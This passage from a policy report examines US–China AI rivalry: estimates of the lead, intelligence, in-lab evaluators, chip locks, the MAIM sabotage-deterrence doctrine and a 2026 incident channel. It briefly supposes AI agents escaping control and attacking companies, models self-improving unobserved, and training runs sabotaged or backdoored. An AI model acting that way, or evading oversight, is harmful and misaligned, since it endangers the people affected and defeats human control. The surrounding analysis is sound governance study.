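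Interests don't explain everything people say and do. Amazon sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, yet it alerted the government to the Fable jailbreak. Transformer accepts that some people who warn of a race are sincere. Sacks's record shows that his conclusion didn't depend on his estimate of the gap, but he could have held a firm view about regulation.

In the public statements here, people choose the figures that help their case. The range of defensible figures is wide enough that they rarely need to say anything false. The strongest sign that interests shape a claim would be an organisation changing its estimate when its interests change, with no new evidence. None of these statements clearly shows that.

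### Decisions in China

American controls have affected Chinese decisions more clearly than estimates of the American lead have. According to Chow, Chinese developers put more effort into better algorithms and into following American advances quickly after the first chip controls of October 2022. Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in South-East Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers a few days after K3's launch to save capacity for existing customers.

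China was already trying to make its own chips years before the 2022 controls, through its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip fund. The controls could still have made that effort more urgent by guaranteeing Chinese chipmakers customers who can't buy Nvidia's best products. An executive at a Chinese cloud company dismissed the worry that importing American chips would slow the effort, but he also wanted the chips.

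The June order also affected foreign customers' choices. It raised doubts about the reliability of American AI and gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 an opportunity abroad, according to *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026). Z.ai released the model four days after Anthropic switched off Fable, too soon for the shutdown to have been the reason Z.ai built it.

Around the same time, Chinese officials began discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models. Axios found that American officials were considering ways to keep Chinese users from accessing American models. Beijing may have been copying Washington, or it may have decided that China's models had become worth protecting. The second explanation would mean that Chinese officials thought their country was closer to the frontier than Tang Jie had suggested in January.

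## Can the two sides learn more about each other safely?

Washington and Beijing could each learn more about the other's AI, but some methods would expose military or commercial secrets, and others could look like preparations for an attack.

| Method | What it would reveal | What it would miss | Secrets it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| National intelligence | Unreleased models, private plans, hidden data centres | Decisions that nobody has made yet; small projects that leave few traces | The target's, and sometimes the spies' own methods |
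| Independent tests of released models | What the public version can do | Unreleased models | Almost none if the weights are public |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | Internal models, and whether work on them has slowed | Secret projects elsewhere | Training methods and future products |
| Accounting for large chip clusters | The largest training run a country could support | What the chips are computing, and how efficiently | Locations and capacity of data centres |
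| Direct exchange between governments | Intentions and incidents | Whatever a government hides or doesn't know | Only what officials choose to disclose |

### Better intelligence

Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that if the US government ever took over AGI development, the project should spend heavily on finding out how far China had got. She cites the Manhattan Project, whose scientists accepted extra risks partly because they overestimated their rivals, and she thinks Western observers have also overestimated Chinese AI in the past. The government could pay research groups to do some of this work from public data. For the rest, she suggests an office in the Defense Department, similar to the Office of Net Assessment, which used to forecast long-term military trends.

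The wartime example supports only part of this plan. By late 1944 the Americans had learned that Germany was far from a bomb, and they carried on anyway. Intelligence can make a project safer only if it arrives early and someone has the authority to slow down in response. Hastings-Woodhouse would give a board of technical experts the authority to halt training. If the project paused because of a catastrophic risk, the government would tell China, ideally with evidence that China could verify, and seek a treaty.

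More spying could also make both sides feel less safe. A hacker who can read a laboratory's files may be able to damage its models too, and the laboratory can't easily tell whether the goal is spying or sabotage.

Testing open-weight models is far less risky, because the developer has already published whatever the tests could expose. An American company could let Chinese testers run a closed model on the company's servers with the safeguards off, but that would show a rival government the hacking capabilities that Washington meant to protect when it restricted Mythos.

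### Evaluators inside laboratories

In September, Amodei proposed having outside evaluators work inside AI companies. These evaluators could record when staff first used each model. Analysts need those dates to estimate the internal gap, but mostly don't have them.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that such evaluators, from an organisation like the testing group METR, could also make it easier for companies to slow down together. If safety knowledge advances at half a company's top speed, a company that broke the safe pace by running at full speed would gain a lead of seven and a half weeks of full-speed progress if evaluators reported it after 15 weeks, but only one week if they reported it after two. Faster reporting would therefore make companies less tempted to cheat and less worried that others would.

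However, evaluators help only companies that would already prefer a safe pace but don't trust each other to keep to it.

For evaluations to work between countries, the rival government also has to believe the evaluators' reports. Beijing might not trust an American organisation that works closely with American laboratories. It would trust a Chinese evaluator more, but Anthropic would be very unlikely to give one access while accusing Chinese developers of copying its models. As a compromise, evaluators from a third country could answer a few agreed questions, such as whether a company has started a training run above a certain size, and report nothing else.

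### Accounting for chips

Nuclear inspectors can measure how highly a plant has enriched its uranium, which helps them tell reactor fuel from weapons material. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that inspectors in a data centre would find no physical difference between a permitted computation and a forbidden one. They could count the chips and measure the electricity to work out how large a training run could be, but to learn more they would have to monitor the computing as it happened.

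Governments could instead build the rules into the chips. Hastings-Woodhouse describes two designs from a RAND study. Under offline licensing, a chip works only if it has a licence. Under the "fixed set" design, networking limits stop anyone from joining chips into a large cluster. A more flexible design, FlexHEG, would let chips enforce many rules that governments had agreed on. An early report on FlexHEG estimated that a convincing prototype would take about 18 months of concerted work.

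Both governments would have to trust these locks. Whoever issues the licences can also withhold them, so Beijing would probably refuse locks whose licences Washington controlled. Locks on new American chips would also not cover older chips or those China makes itself. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best Nvidia chips it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, the locks would cover a shrinking share of China's computing power.

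Designing verification tools together could help. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists jointly tested seismic equipment for checking compliance with a treaty that limited the size of underground nuclear tests. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) found that verification and shared safety protocols were among the areas best suited to joint research. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists have urged the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development.

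### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival could also use an inventory of large data centres to choose which buildings to attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the ability to make such attacks could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI. They argue that any state that bids for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that this threat can deter the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

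A state would start by spying on the rival's project. It could then covertly sabotage the project, for example by hacking the training process so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's power or cooling with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a US project prepare for a nuclear-armed state threatening to strike it.

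The threat works only if the state sees the bid in time, and it may not. A missile force takes years to build, but a laboratory could make a decisive advance by changing its methods, without its data centre looking any different from outside. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that AI capabilities may jump suddenly. Neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations until the company released R1, even though it wasn't trying to hide them.

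Waiting for proof may therefore mean acting too late, but a state that acts on suspicion will often be wrong. Suppose a rival makes a secret bid in 5% of years. An intelligence agency raises the alarm in 80% of those years, but also in 10% of the years with no bid. Only about 30% of its alarms would be real. For 90% of them to be real, the agency would have to cut its false alarms from 10% of the years with no bid to about 0.5%.

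The paper argues that states don't have to judge a project from outside, because their intelligence agencies are likely to learn the details through espionage. It also recommends more transparency, including AI-assisted inspections that would protect confidential information, so that states can tell a threatening project from an ordinary commercial one.

This answer is fairly convincing for a project as large as GPT-6 Astra, which needed more than 100,000 chips. It is less convincing for the most important step, when a model begins to improve itself, because spies who had found the data centre might still not know whether that had happened. MAIM also works best when each side's projects are easy to spy on, but that would make them easy for thieves and terrorists to steal from.

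### The 2026 dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Bucknall and colleagues note. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start talks on AI between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Officials from both countries discussed AI shortly before Xi's visit to Washington that September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

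During the visit, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to set up a channel to tell each other about AI incidents. The White House announced this on 25 September, and Beijing confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical. The White House, though, called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would be "by November". Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would be "in November".

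The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The term itself matters little, but the difference between the two accounts is a reason to be careful when only one government has described an agreement.

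The two governments also want different things from the talks. Bessent said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In a speech on 10 November, quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue was also meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release.

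China hopes the talks will lead to wider rules. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, called in October for rules and standards that could apply globally, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), and his ministry wants the United Nations to play a central role. But Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported. A narrow arrangement between the two countries therefore looks more achievable than a global one.

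Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American chip rule took effect. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a Chinese account in which Xi said, more generally, that AI must stay under human control.

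Even a written promise would be hard to check, because an officer who studies a machine's recommendation and one who approves it without thinking can look the same from outside. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make.

On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. In September he had been reluctant to add any. His announcement gave no details or date, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

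It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. KJZZ and VOA describe what the leaders discussed but mention no separate session of the dialogue, though the governments may have counted the leaders' meeting as the exchange. The incident channel may not be working yet, since on 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

### What can rivals share without causing alarm?

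The two governments would do best to share information about what they are doing rather than how capable their models are, because news that a rival is close in capability can cause alarm, while proof that it has slowed down makes restraint easier. But it is hard to share information about activities without also revealing capabilities.

Sharing safety research may offer a way round the problem, and it has a precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. The locks also didn't make Soviet bombs more powerful.

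AI safety methods often improve the product. Training a model on human ratings of its answers, for example, makes it better behaved and more useful. Bucknall and colleagues warn that working together could therefore speed up AI everywhere or help a rival catch up. It could also leak secrets, or give someone the chance to plant a hidden flaw in shared software.

Sharing testing methods, as Bessent proposed, could be safe or dangerous depending on which details are shared. Officials could explain how they switch off a model's safeguards for a test, or how they estimate the margin of error, without revealing much. The questions in a biological weapons test are far more sensitive, because they can show which steps experts think are hardest.

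Incident reports can reveal capabilities too. A full account of the July attack on Hugging Face would show a foreign government what an unreleased OpenAI model could do, and perhaps how to copy the attack. But a warning can be much shorter. If American agents got loose and started attacking Chinese companies, Beijing would most urgently need to know that Washington hadn't ordered the attack, which systems were at risk and how to stop it. The victims would soon discover the agents' abilities anyway, so the warning would reveal little. Reporting an accident contained within the laboratory would reveal more, and it would help the other side less unless it exposed a danger that both sides' models shared.

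Beijing would also have to believe the warning, since a government that had launched a cyberattack could call it an accident. Proving that it was an accident might require the logs and technical details that the shorter report leaves out. It would help if officials regularly used the channel for minor incidents, because each side could check the other's early reports against what it saw on its own networks. The channel also needs laws or agreements that make companies report quickly, because governments can pass on only what companies tell them.

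### The case for keeping some uncertainty

Complete openness could be dangerous even if it were possible. It would alarm close rivals, give saboteurs a map of the data centres, and help others copy successful methods.

Secrecy can also cause alarm. During the missile gap scare, Americans with incomplete information believed the Soviets had hundreds of missiles that didn't exist. Limited openness, in which both sides agree in advance on what each may see, is more promising than full secrecy or full openness.

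The Open Skies Treaty let its members look for large military movements without seeing every secret. They could fly unarmed planes over one another's territory, but only with approved sensors of limited resolution. The country being observed could inspect the plane first or supply its own. But even a well-designed arrangement lasts only as long as governments value it. The United States left the treaty in 2020, and Russia left in 2021.

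For AI, the equivalent of a limited camera might be a yes-or-no answer. Inspectors could confirm that no cluster had run a training job above an agreed size that month, without reporting any model's scores. A government can tolerate not knowing whether its rival is four months behind or eight if it can check that both are keeping to an agreed pace. The check would work only while the computing power used to train a model remained a good guide to its ability. If developers learned to make the same model with half the computing power, a run just under the limit could produce a model that once needed a run twice as large. The two sides would then have to lower the limit, and to agree on how far, they would have to share some of the information about capabilities that the yes-or-no answer was meant to protect.
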